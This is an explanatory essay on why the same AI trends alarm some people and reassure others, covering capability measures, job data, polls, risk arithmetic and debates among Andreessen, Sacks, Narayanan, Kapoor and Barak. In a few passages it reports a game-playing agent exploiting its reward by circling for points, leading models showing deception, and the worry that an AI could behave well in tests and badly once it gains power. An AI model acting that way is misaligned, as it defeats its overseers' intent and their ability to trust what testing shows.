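# Why the same AI trends alarm some people and reassure others

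## The AI trends, the risks and the groups who judge them

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved fast in the past few years, and people who follow the same news disagree sharply about how much to fear it. Some expect mass unemployment, or think that AI could kill most of humanity. Others expect a useful technology with ordinary problems, and often describe their view as "non-alarmist". They disagree partly about facts, such as how fast the technology is moving. But two people who accept all the same figures can still disagree, because one lives on savings and the other depends on next month's pay, or because one is thinking about losing a job and the other about human extinction. Arguments about AI tend to mix up how likely a harm is, who would bear it, and how people feel about it.

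### What everyone is looking at

Much of the argument about capability is about one measure, the "time horizon", which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes estimates of it for each model. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to AI agents (models that have tools and work through a task on their own) and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human needs. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. When it succeeds, it usually finishes several times faster than the person would.

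"Half the time" is an average across tasks with very different success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded at every attempt on a third, failed at every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizons have grown exponentially, doubling at fairly regular intervals, and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because its tasks could no longer gauge models that strong. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. The alarming reading of the chart comes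 mostly from extending the curve. Ten more doublings would turn a two-hour horizon into one of about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work.

The calmer reading rests on the differences between METR's tasks and real jobs. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a full day of anyone's job. The tasks come with clear instructions and a computer can mark the results, while most jobs involve other people and outcomes that no program can score. The people AI is compared with are also closer to new hires than to workers who know the project. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on AI work inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam still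 calls the real capabilities impressive. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, so the dispute is over how much to shorten the horizons for real work.

The speed of the trend is more certain than its current level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long humans take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between different people's times would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3, so GPT-5's horizon could be anywhere from about one hour to a little over five.

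The figures for use at work are more modest. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running survey of US employees, 16% said in August 2026 that they used AI daily at work, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. Daily use reached 44% in technology, 29% in finance and 24% in professional services, but no more than 17% in any of the other seven industries. Kemp (2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, also for Gallup, found that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most report no change in collaboration or mental effort. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, reports that employees who use AI are more likely to hold good jobs already. People who know AI from their own work are therefore not representative of workers as a whole.

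Call centres are a sensible place to look for lost jobs, since chatbots also answer routine questions. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, reports that the number of people working in call centres worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, most steeply in the latest, and in no other quarter since 2009. The data support both a calm reading, that about one job in nineteen has been lost over nearly three years, and a worried one, that a decade of growth has turned into a decline that is speeding up.

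It is harder to tell whether AI caused the fall, and Revelio Labs writes only that the decline "coincided with" the rise of chatbots. Its best evidence is that call-centre jobs in middle-income countries grew in step with other office jobs there until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and have since stalled or shrunk while the other office jobs have kept growing. This rules out a general slump in office work as the cause, but not some other change specific to call centres.

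The Straits Times' opinion piece *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) offers contrary evidence from the Philippines, where the outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* also describes a steep rise in overseas call-centre employment. Some of this is compatible with Revelio's numbers. The Philippine total includes IT and back-office work as well as phone work, and the global decline began in rich countries, so companies may be cutting jobs at home while hiring abroad. But Revelio also finds that call centres in middle-income countries are stalling, which still conflicts with the reports of growth.

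### Three kinds of harm

Job displacement is the loss of work or pay because AI does tasks that employers used to pay people to do. The definition includes pay because displaced workers often find new jobs that pay less. Among former call-centre workers in middle-income countries who moved to new jobs, Revelio Labs found that 10.8% went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

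Misuse and social harm is a looser category that covers both the deliberate use of AI to defraud, hack or deceive and unintended damage, such as children growing dependent on chatbots. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, a 2026 analysis by the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that adults under 30 largely expect AI to make connection and creativity harder to find, which can worry people even if their jobs are safe.

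Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI kills a very large number of people or permanently takes control from humanity, with extinction as the extreme case. It overlaps with misuse, because someone who used AI to design a deadly pathogen would be misusing it and, if enough people died, causing a catastrophe.

Some trends are more relevant to one of these harms than to another. Call-centre headcounts provide evidence about displacement but almost none about extinction. The time horizon matters for both. METR's November measurements concern abilities relevant to AI research, which matter because AI that can do AI research could speed up its own improvement.

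Because the harms are so different, a person can be calm about one and alarmed about another. For example, a retired civil servant with a pension and a paid-off house might read about the doubling time, think there is a real chance that AI slips out of human control in her grandchildren's lifetime, and lose sleep over it. The call-centre figures don't worry her, because she has no job to lose. Her nephew, who answers the phone for an airline, might regard talk of extinction as science fiction but look at job listings most evenings. Both would say yes if a pollster asked whether they were worried about AI.

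### Probability, severity and fear

In the technical sense, risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. A worker with a 10% chance of losing $30,000 in pay over the next five years faces an expected loss of $3,000, and so does a worker with a 1% chance of losing $300,000 over the same period. The period has to be stated, because a 10% chance means little without one. Expected loss also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. If everyone in a country earned the same, the total loss would be identical whether AI cut every worker's pay by 2% or eliminated all the pay of one worker in fifty, though few people would regard those as the same event.

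Multiplying the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill can give a very large number even when the probability is small. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction comes to 80 million expected deaths, and a one in ten thousand chance comes to 800,000. This is how someone can worry about extinction more than anything else while thinking it will probably never happen. Others distrust the calculation. An insurer can estimate the odds of a house fire from decades of claims, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes, so the probability is a judgement, and a small change in it can change the result by millions of deaths. The lack of data does make the estimate imprecise, but it is no reason to think the true number is low.

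An estimate of this sort is different from perceived risk, which is how large a danger seems to a person, who may never have put a number on it. Both are different from emotion. The three often rise and fall together, but not always. One researcher may put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and still be in good spirits, while a neighbour feels dread whenever AI comes up on the news but, if pressed for a number, says 1%. Calling the researcher calm and the neighbour alarmed describes their feelings correctly but wrongly suggests that the neighbour's estimate is higher.

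### Income, wealth and the people in the comparison

Who would bear a harm depends a good deal on money, but people often use "rich" and "poor" without distinguishing income from wealth. Income is what a household receives in a year, and wealth is what it owns minus what it owes. A surgeon a few years out of training may earn $300,000 and still have negative wealth, because she owes more on her student loans and mortgage than her house and savings are worth. A retired couple who live on $35,000 a year in a paid-off house worth $500,000 are far wealthier than she is.

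A household usually can't spend the value of its house right away, though. Liquid savings are money it can spend at once, such as bank deposits. Dividing them by monthly spending gives a rough idea of how long the household could go without pay, before counting unemployment benefit or a partner's wages. If the surgeon spends $15,000 a month and has $20,000 in the bank, she could last about six weeks. A clerk who spends $2,500 a month and has $30,000 in the bank could last a year. A household is wage-dependent if it could not keep up its usual spending for long without its pay, however large that pay is. The surgeon's household is wage-dependent, and the clerk's is much less so.

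Wage earners live mainly on their pay, so AI affects them through their jobs. It affects savers and investors through the value of what they own, and a shareholder can gain when a company replaces staff with software. Many people belong to both groups, such as an office worker whose pension fund holds shares in the companies that might replace her.

The other groups differ in what they know or how well they predict. An AI expert is usually a published AI researcher, but the definition varies between studies and is worth checking each time. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, where entrants give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. They may have no special knowledge of AI. The general public means, in practice, a sample of a country's adults, whose views on AI often differ from the experts'.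 These groups also overlap. For example, a researcher at an AI company is an expert who also has a financial interest in the subject of the forecast, through a salary and possibly shares in the company, which is worth knowing but does not make the forecast wrong.

### How to read a poll

Most evidence about how these groups feel comes from polls, so it matters who answered them. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, from a panel that it uses to represent the whole adult population. In a simple random sample of that size, chance alone can move a result by about 1.7 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 500 people, the margin is over 4 points, so small differences between age groups may be noise. It also matters whether a percentage counts people or organisations. Gallup found that 49% of employees say their organisation has integrated AI, but its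 commentary describes this as 49% of organisations. These are different quantities because a survey of employees counts a large employer many times.

Question wording matters just as much. Among employees whose organisations have adopted AI, Gallup found that 65% see a positive effect on their productivity, while 14% strongly agree that AI has transformed how work gets done. Some of that gap is real, and some comes from comparing "positive" with "strongly agree". The most important mistake to avoid here is confusing "for you" with "for society". Pew asked whether AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. Of all adults, 71% said yes, as did 63% of those aged 65 and over, few of whom will be looking for work in 2046. People can forecast job losses for the country while feeling quite secure themselves. Pew's other main question, whether people are more concerned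 than excited about AI in daily life, measures a feeling, not how likely they think any outcome is.

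## What people claim when they call a view alarmist or non-alarmist

Critics call a view alarmist when they think it overstates a danger or expresses it with more fear than the evidence supports. They may be objecting to the probability it gives, the severity it predicts or its tone. Suppose a columnist writes that AI will probably wipe out half of all office jobs within five years, and that every office worker should be terrified. One reader might put the chance at 5%. Another might agree that the jobs will go, but expect most of the people in them to find similar work within months at slightly lower pay. A third might accept both the chance and the damage, and object only to the call for terror, because terror doesn't help people retrain. All three could call the column alarmist, even though they disagree about whether the jobs will survive.

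Calling a view "non-alarmist" conveys even less than calling it "alarmist". It describes the view or its tone as calm, which addresses the complaint about tone but leaves open how likely or severe the harm is. A surveyor can calmly report that a house has a 2% chance of flooding in any given year. Nobody would call the report alarmist, but the chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage is about 45%.

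People who call a view alarmist usually object to both its tone and its claims about the danger. In September 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." That is a complaint about tone, but according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he also suggested that the fears are overblown, which is a claim about the danger. Marc Andreessen made both complaints in a 2023 essay for a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. He complained of "hysterical fear and paranoia" and argued that AI cannot decide to kill humanity, because it is code that people own and control, with no goals and no evolved drive to survive.

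The argument that AI has no goals matters most, because it would put the probability of catastrophe near zero if it were right. But software can do damage without wanting anything in the way an animal does. One program learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly and hitting the same targets for points, without ever finishing the race. It had no evolved drives, yet it pursued something its makers had not intended. This example doesn't show that a much more capable system could do the same on a catastrophic scale, but the fact that AI is mathematics doesn't rule it out.

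### Earlier panics, and the jobs that came back

The most familiar argument for calm is that earlier fears of new technology were mostly wrong and the fear of AI is the same kind of fear, so it is probably wrong too. Andreessen writes that every important technology, from electric lighting to the car, radio and the internet, set off a moral panic, and he recommends Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old scares.

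However, an archive of pessimists' mistakes leaves out the pessimists who were right, such as those who warned about asbestos and leaded petrol. Andreessen concedes that many new technologies led to bad outcomes, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to fear. His premise still has some force. Predictions that a new machine will ruin society have a poor record, so a new one deserves some initial doubt. That record is much less useful for judging warnings of human extinction, since people can only look back on such warnings if none has come true.

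The version about jobs is stronger because it comes with a mechanism, which The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of 'White-Collar Bloodbath'?* sets out. Employers replace people with machines only if the machines make something cheaper or better. Customers then spend the money they save on other things, which somebody has to provide. People who expect permanent unemployment assume there is a fixed amount of work to share out, which economists call the lump of labour fallacy. Farming employed about 70% of American workers in the mid-nineteenth century and employs about 2% now, without leaving the other 68% idle. The article also quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who points out that output per worker is over four times what it was in 1952, so a quarter as many workers could produce what the country produced then, but employment has tripled. Andreessen adds that wages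 should rise as well, because workers with better tools produce more and employers compete for them.

This is good evidence against the simple fear that each job a machine takes is permanently lost to the economy. It is less reassuring for individual workers. The fall in farm employment took about 170 years, or 0.4 percentage points a year, slowly enough that much of it could happen through farmers' children choosing other work. The same shift in 20 years would mean 3.4 points a year and would affect many people in mid-career. Total employment also doesn't show which people lost work. If a weaver of 55 never works again and a boy of 15 becomes a railway clerk, the total is the same as before.

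The most important premise is that people will be better or cheaper than machines at the new work. It has held so far. Looms could weave but couldn't keep accounts, so displaced weavers or their children could move into offices. One of The Daily Economy's examples of a new job is the "plant nanny", who looks after other people's houseplants, partly by video. If AI can do that job and most of the others that people invent, customers' spare money will create demand for more AI.

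Andreessen and The Daily Economy both consider what would happen if AI became better than people at everything. Andreessen replies that the cycle would repeat, with prices falling towards zero and new industries hiring people and AI as fast as they could. The Daily Economy answers that everything would be free and unemployment would no longer be worth worrying about. But somebody would own the machines, and land and electricity would still be scarce. A person with no wage and no assets would need a share of the abundance from someone who had it, and the lump of labour argument doesn't explain why the owners would hand it over. The argument supports calm about the total number of jobs as long as people keep an advantage in something, but calm about pay also requires that advantage to be worth a living wage.

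### When a precaution pays

Suppose the historical argument succeeds completely, and the record of false alarms does make the danger unlikely. It would still not follow that precautions are a waste. That depends on a comparison that the word "alarmist" leaves out. A precaution is worth taking when

probability × effectiveness × loss > cost.

Here probability is the chance of the harm if nobody takes the precaution, effectiveness is the fraction of that expected harm the precaution would prevent, and loss and cost are in the same units. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and the loss would be 50. If the precaution works perfectly, it is worth taking when the probability is above 1/50, or 2%. If it prevents only half the expected harm, the threshold doubles to 4%. Someone who thinks there is a 95% chance that nothing will happen should still take the precaution in either case.

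A run of false alarms lowers the probability that the next alarm is real. Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating the chance of something from its record so far, gives a rough estimate of how much. After *n* alarms that all proved false, the rule puts the chance that the next one is real at 1/(*n* + 2). After twenty false alarms, that chance is 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, which is low enough to make dismissing the next alarm understandable but still more than twice the 2% threshold. It would take 48 consecutive false alarms to reach the threshold, or 498 if the loss were 500 instead of 50.

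The same arithmetic can favour doing nothing. If the precaution costs 10 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 20%, and four false alarms are enough to make the precaution not worth taking. The formula is crude, since it treats all alarms as alike and assumes no prior knowledge, but the general point doesn't depend on it. The history of technology panics is evidence about only one of the four quantities, so the other three have to be estimated from other evidence.

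People sometimes use this reasoning to justify anything by assuming an enormous loss. Andreessen objects to campaigners who argue that because he can't rule out catastrophe, the world must accept drastic measures, even airstrikes on data centres. The decision rule partly supports him, because "you can't rule it out" isn't a probability, and the very large harm from a policy that risks war must be weighed against its benefits.

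### AI as a normal technology

The argument that AI will spread slowly owes much to *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of and that it will change society over decades, as such tools usually do. The word doesn't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

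"AI as Normal Technology" divides AI progress into four stages: researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies turn it into products; people and firms decide to use the products; and organisations rearrange themselves around them. In this account, a leap in the first stage doesn't speed up the others. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors had done little for measured productivity, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because it had relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Many people can also use a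 technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

If all this is right, institutions will have time to adapt, which would reduce the severity of most harms more than their probability. Narayanan and Kapoor still think a "normal technology" can do serious harm. They list massive job losses in particular occupations, growing inequality and mass surveillance among the likely effects of normal AI, and say that these matter far more than the catastrophic risks if their view is correct.

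They are much calmer about misalignment, by which they mean AI acting against the intentions of its developer or user. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurement settled the matter. A risk that is speculative in this sense isn't necessarily tiny, and it can be worth investigating.

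They doubt the catastrophe because they think nobody hands important decisions to an untested machine. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would switch it off and redesign it long before giving it control of a factory. The obvious worry is that a system could behave well during tests and badly once it has power. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that AI will also help to solve.

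The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that the slow steps in their chain may not protect anyone from a danger that arises at its start. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as the model is trained, without persuading customers or rebuilding factories. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it, and this is the two sides' main disagreement. Some recent evidence goes against them. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that unreleased models at Anthropic found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, so it has broken nothing yet. But it worried cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group, and the models that found it had not spread through the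 economy.

The essay also describes what its authors consider the median outcome, the one in the middle of the range, and they have not tried to attach probabilities. They could be right about the median even if the chance of something much worse were 5%, above the example's 2% threshold.

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that use of the number. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no track record to draw on and no exact model like the one a poker player has of the deck, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If informed guesses run from 0.1% to 20%, a threshold of 2% falls within that range, so the calculation can't show whether the threshold is met. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this, but the same uncertainty affects every option, including doing nothing, which makes sense only if the probability is low enough.

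In practice, the disagreement is mainly over expensive measures, especially rules that limit who may build powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour "resilience", meaning steps taken in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They support early warning systems, whistleblower protection and more research on risks, which they expect to help whatever AI turns out to be. These measures cost much less than restrictions, and if a precaution costs 0.01 instead of 1, the threshold drops from 2% to 0.02%, which most people's estimates exceed. But Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting who may build powerful AI would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone dependent on the same few systems, which could make a catastrophe more likely. They therefore suspect that such limits have negative effectiveness in the decision rule. If so, no probability of catastrophe, whether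 1% or 10%, is high enough to justify them.

### Who gains from the warning

Some critics question the motives of people who raise the alarm. Andreessen borrows the terms "Baptists" and "Bootleggers" from economists who study Prohibition. Baptists are sincere reformers, who wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it did harm, and Bootleggers are people who profit from the ban. He counts much of the AI safety profession as Bootleggers who are "paid to be doomers". He thinks Bootleggers tend to win, and his example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers had wanted to break up the largest American banks, but the same banks ended up larger.

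Sacks makes a narrower argument, about companies. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes his charge that the firm pursued a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the charge "perplexing". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control of the rules meant to restrain it. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes Sacks as using the phrase to mean that Anthropic plays on fear of AI to win government action. Sacks repeated the charge at the end of November 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a law requiring risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next. The law would also let the government block training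 or releases. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks objecting that these are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The worry that compliance costs would burden small companies more than large ones is plausible. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company bringing in $50 billion and twice the revenue of a start-up bringing in $10 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports the same worry from other critics, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that a complicated certification process would require.

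One argument is that strict rules protect large companies from competition, because large companies can bear the fixed costs more easily than small ones. This would give large companies a motive to exaggerate the danger that justifies the rules. That may all be true, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller. If a company would issue the warning whether or not it was true, the warning is not evidence either way, so a sensible listener goes back to what they believed before hearing it and has no reason to think the danger is smaller than they did then. Andreessen also writes that impugning motives is not enough and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits, but he later says he will question the motives anyway.

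The motives are also harder to judge than the charge suggests. Axios notes that the companies lobbying hardest for regulation have the most to lose from a slowdown. They may expect the rules to hurt their rivals more, or they may mean what they say. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, which is a real if modest sacrifice. According to VandeHei and Allen, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models altogether. It is hard to see how that would enrich them, especially if they own shares.

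David Karpf, a longtime critic of essays by technology executives, points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very worried about AI but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but he rejects letting the industry police itself. He argues that outside monitors restrain banks because the government can impose serious penalties, and that Amodei's September proposals lacked that force. Noah, in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), also wants regulation but doesn't want to leave its design to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both writers rightly see no contradiction between distrusting the people who warn of a danger and taking the danger seriously.

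Suspicion about motives also has to apply to everyone. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and Sacks comes from the same business. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raised the question of whether Sacks, with that background, was hypocritical to accuse Anthropic of self-interest, and whether Anthropic was hypocritical to speak of fear while spending billions on the technology it feared. If we discount what all of them say, we still have to judge the probability of catastrophe from the other evidence.

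Sacks's point is relevant to how the rules are written. If fixed costs are the problem, a law could exempt small developers. But safety advocates have long worried about small models too, because people can download them and strip out the safeguards, so an exemption would also carry risks.

### "You will be OK"

One argument for calm is that people shouldn't dwell on what they cannot control, which would apply even if the alarming estimates were right. The fullest recent version came from an exchange on LessWrong in the last days of 2025. In *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*, a young writer described feeling both hopeless and in a terrible hurry. Boaz Barak, a 51-year-old Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI on alignment (making AI do what people intend), replied that the writer was "extremely likely" to live through their 30s and 40s, and probably past 100. One reader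 asked him to put a number on "extremely likely". Around New Year he posted a longer answer, *You will be OK*.

Barak's post argues that if you can't change the probability of doom, worrying won't reduce it and will spoil your life if doom never comes. He therefore advises people to focus on the possibility that it won't, and notes that Americans and Russians who grew up with a real chance of nuclear war still went about their lives. Where people have some control, as with traffic accidents, he recommends taking ordinary precautions, such as wearing a seatbelt, and then putting the matter out of mind. He limits this advice to individuals and writes that companies and societies should worry about catastrophe as long as its probability isn't practically zero.

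This reasoning doesn't show that X is small. It would work about as well if X were 40% as if it were 4%, and Barak declined to debate the figure. This made the title a problem, because most people would read it as a forecast. One commenter objected that "you will be OK" is a statement of fact, while "you should feel OK" is a plan of action, and that the post mostly defended the plan. The claims "the danger is small" and "the tone should be calm" differ in the same way.

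Barak added a note on 1 January 2026 that separated his prediction from his working hypothesis. He predicts that the most likely outcome is a vast improvement in most people's lives, comparable to the improvement since pre-industrial times. His working hypothesis is that people should live day to day as if they will be OK, even though nobody is in some possible futures. He offered a longer and more accurate title, to the effect that readers will most likely be OK and should in any case spend most of their time assuming so, but kept the short one. The note makes his position clearer, but "most likely" still covers everything from 51% to 99%, and the reader who asked for a number wanted to know where in that range he stood.

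Another reader objected that people shouldn't ignore a bad outcome just because a good one is more likely. People avoid smoking and wear seatbelts even though most smokers don't die of lung cancer and most drivers never have a fatal crash. This reader would call a risk "not worth thinking about" only if its probability were well under 1%. Barak replied that he had said more or less the same, since he also recommends sensible precautions. Their agreement leaves open which precautions would be sensible for AI.

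Workers may have some ways to reduce their risk from AI. A young accountant might estimate that she has a 5% chance of losing $40,000 in pay to AI, and that a training course would halve that chance. The course would be worth 0.05 × 0.5 × $40,000, or $1,000, so she should take it if the fee and the value of her time come to less than that. Once she has taken it, further worry doesn't help her, and Barak's advice is sound.

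Extinction is different because no private precaution works. People can protect themselves only by reducing the danger for everyone, through politics, research or a choice of career, and any one person's effect is minute. In the discussion under *Turning 20 in the probable pre-apocalypse*, one commenter guessed that a committed individual might reasonably aim to lower the chance of doom by between 0.0001% and 0.01%. Another thought that nothing he could do would change it noticeably. For someone who cares only about their own survival, the difference between these positions hardly matters, and the danger is in practice "beyond your control". But 0.0001% of 8 billion lives is 8,000 lives. If the lower guess is even roughly right, and it may well be far too high, the danger is outside a person's control only in the sense that they can't save themselves.

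Reassurance also suits some audiences better than others. One commenter on *You will be OK* imagined a ship's captain who hears that there is an 80% chance of hitting an iceberg and tells the crew to concentrate on the other 20%. The parody is unfair to Barak, who had told companies and governments to prepare for the worst, but it does show that his advice doesn't suit people who can change the outcome. Passengers can't steer, so they can reasonably concentrate on the 20%, but a captain who told the crew to do so would be negligent. Citizens of a democracy are somewhere in between, because they have some control over politics together but lose it if each of them decides that they have none.

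One young reader, who said they felt adrift, replied that it was easier to feel things would be fine as a Harvard professor with a well-paid job at a leading AI company and probably more savings than the reader could build up in ten more ordinary years. The reader compared the post to standing on a hill and telling people in a seaside village that they will be fine as a tsunami comes in. The wave might cover the hill too, the reader added, but nobody would choose to be on the beach.

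Barak agreed that he was materially comfortable. But if the fear was extinction, he thought a better picture was a man standing on two inches of sand on the same beach, because no hill protects anyone from extinction. He conceded more about jobs, writing that tenured professors of his age have always been more settled than students, but that the uncertainty facing the young is much higher now. He had left out job risks because he didn't think they were what most LessWrong readers worried about.

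Does his comfort count against what he said? One way to test it is to change the speaker. If an unemployed graduate had posted the same text, the comparison with nuclear war would be exactly as good or as bad, and so would the prediction about living standards. On extinction, Barak's savings are no reason to mark down his estimate, because he would die with everyone else. (His employer might be a reason, but that is a question about bias, which his bank balance doesn't answer.)

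On jobs, Barak's position affects what his claim means, because "OK" covers a wider range of outcomes for someone whose savings can pay the bills during a job search than for someone without savings. If demand for programmers fell for two years, a professor might find the interruption interesting, while a graduate with $900 in the bank might be evicted. Both could agree on the probability of this happening, but only the professor could truthfully say "I will be OK." So the tsunami comparison doesn't refute Barak's forecast, but it shows that the part about money described outcomes that people in his position could more easily live with.

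Barak's comfort may also have influenced which question he answered. Another critic in the thread, who works at MIRI, an organisation that warns of extinction from AI, asked him to set extinction aside and think about a young person trying to plan a career while distinguished experts contradict one another. The critic argued that people with money can prepare for several possible futures, while people starting out mostly can't. Barak first answered that outcomes would be highly correlated, so people would mostly do well or badly together. That is nearly true by definition for extinction but doubtful for employment, since AI could raise average income while making a particular 22-year-old's degree worthless. He later conceded that he had addressed only part of what people fear, and maybe not the most important part.

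In *AI is a Meteor. Don't be a Dinosaur*, a May 2026 column for Harvard's student newspaper, he tells graduating students to master AI and use it as much as they can, whatever they studied, and to hold companies and governments to account as citizens. He expects small teams of young people to do what once took firms of hundreds or thousands. He calls some worries, such as water use, overblown and says others, such as the concentration of power, get too little attention.

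The column's title, which referred to mass extinction, was badly received. When Barak explained that the column was about economic adaptation and not physical survival, another computer scientist, signing as Huck, replied that for most people, earning a living *is* physical survival. Huck wrote that good students of his were struggling to find work while the average OpenAI employee received $1.5 million in total pay. Barak answered that he was optimistic about young people's ability to make a living, because times of transition favour the young if they learn to use the new tools.

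His reasoning about catastrophe hadn't changed. In the LessWrong discussion of the column, he told a reader who put the chance of doom at 92% to think of the column as advice for the other 8%. He also said that none of the models existing at the time could cause human extinction. That is a fairly specific claim about probability, but it doesn't cover later models. Another reader asked whether the meteor could be deflected.

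The advice about work did change. In January, the prediction that young LessWrong readers would do well came with mild conditions, such as looking after their health and not panicking. By May there was a demanding one, to get good at AI quickly without waiting for the university to teach it. This is probably a good precaution for a single student, but it may do less for students as a group. If employers hire fewer beginners over the next few years, a graduate who has mastered the tools may simply get the place that would have gone to a classmate. Barak hopes such graduates will create new work instead of competing for existing jobs. That again depends on the premise, which nobody has yet been able to test for AI, that there will be enough new work that people still do better or more cheaply than machines.

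## Why savings and wages give people different stakes in AI

If new work is slow to appear, how badly a household suffers depends on what it can live on in the meantime. Savings cover the bills after a job loss, and shares may rise for the same reason that wages fall. A worker's largest asset is usually the ability to earn, which they can't sell or swap for a safer one.

### Savings buy time

The number of months a household can last without pay is its liquid savings divided by the part of its monthly spending that other income doesn't cover. A household with $12,000 in the bank that spends $4,000 a month can last three months with no other income. If it receives $1,600 a month in unemployment benefits, it needs only $2,400 a month from savings and can last five months.

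Those extra months can also reduce the eventual loss. Someone who must have a job by the end of the month takes the first offer, even at 30% less pay, while someone with a year's savings can turn it down or retrain. A six-month course that raised pay by $10,000 a year for the rest of a career would easily repay the $24,000 of living costs during the course, but a person with three months' savings can't take it without borrowing.

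Many Americans have little time of this kind. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 household survey, reported in *Savings and Investments*, 55% of adults said they had set aside enough for three months of expenses. Another 15% could have covered three months by borrowing, selling things or using other savings, and 30% could not have covered them at all. The share with a three-month fund was 21% among adults with family incomes under $25,000 and 75% among those with $100,000 or more, so even in the highest-income group a quarter had no such fund. The share was also much lower among adults under 30 (37%) than among those aged 60 and over (71%).

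These answers probably overstate people's savings a little. Only half of adults said they could cover an expense of $2,000 or more from savings right away, but three months without pay would cost most families more than that. The Federal Reserve suggests that some people were counting retirement money, which they would use after losing a job but not to pay a smaller bill.

### Shares as partial insurance

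Suppose a company takes in $100 million a year, pays $60 million in wages and $30 million in other costs, and makes $10 million in profit. It then replaces a third of its staff with AI that costs $8 million a year. Wages fall by $20 million, so after paying for the AI, the company saves $12 million a year and its profit rises to $22 million. If investors expect this to last, they might pay about twice as much for the shares. A dismissed employee who owned shares would lose their wages but gain from the higher share price.

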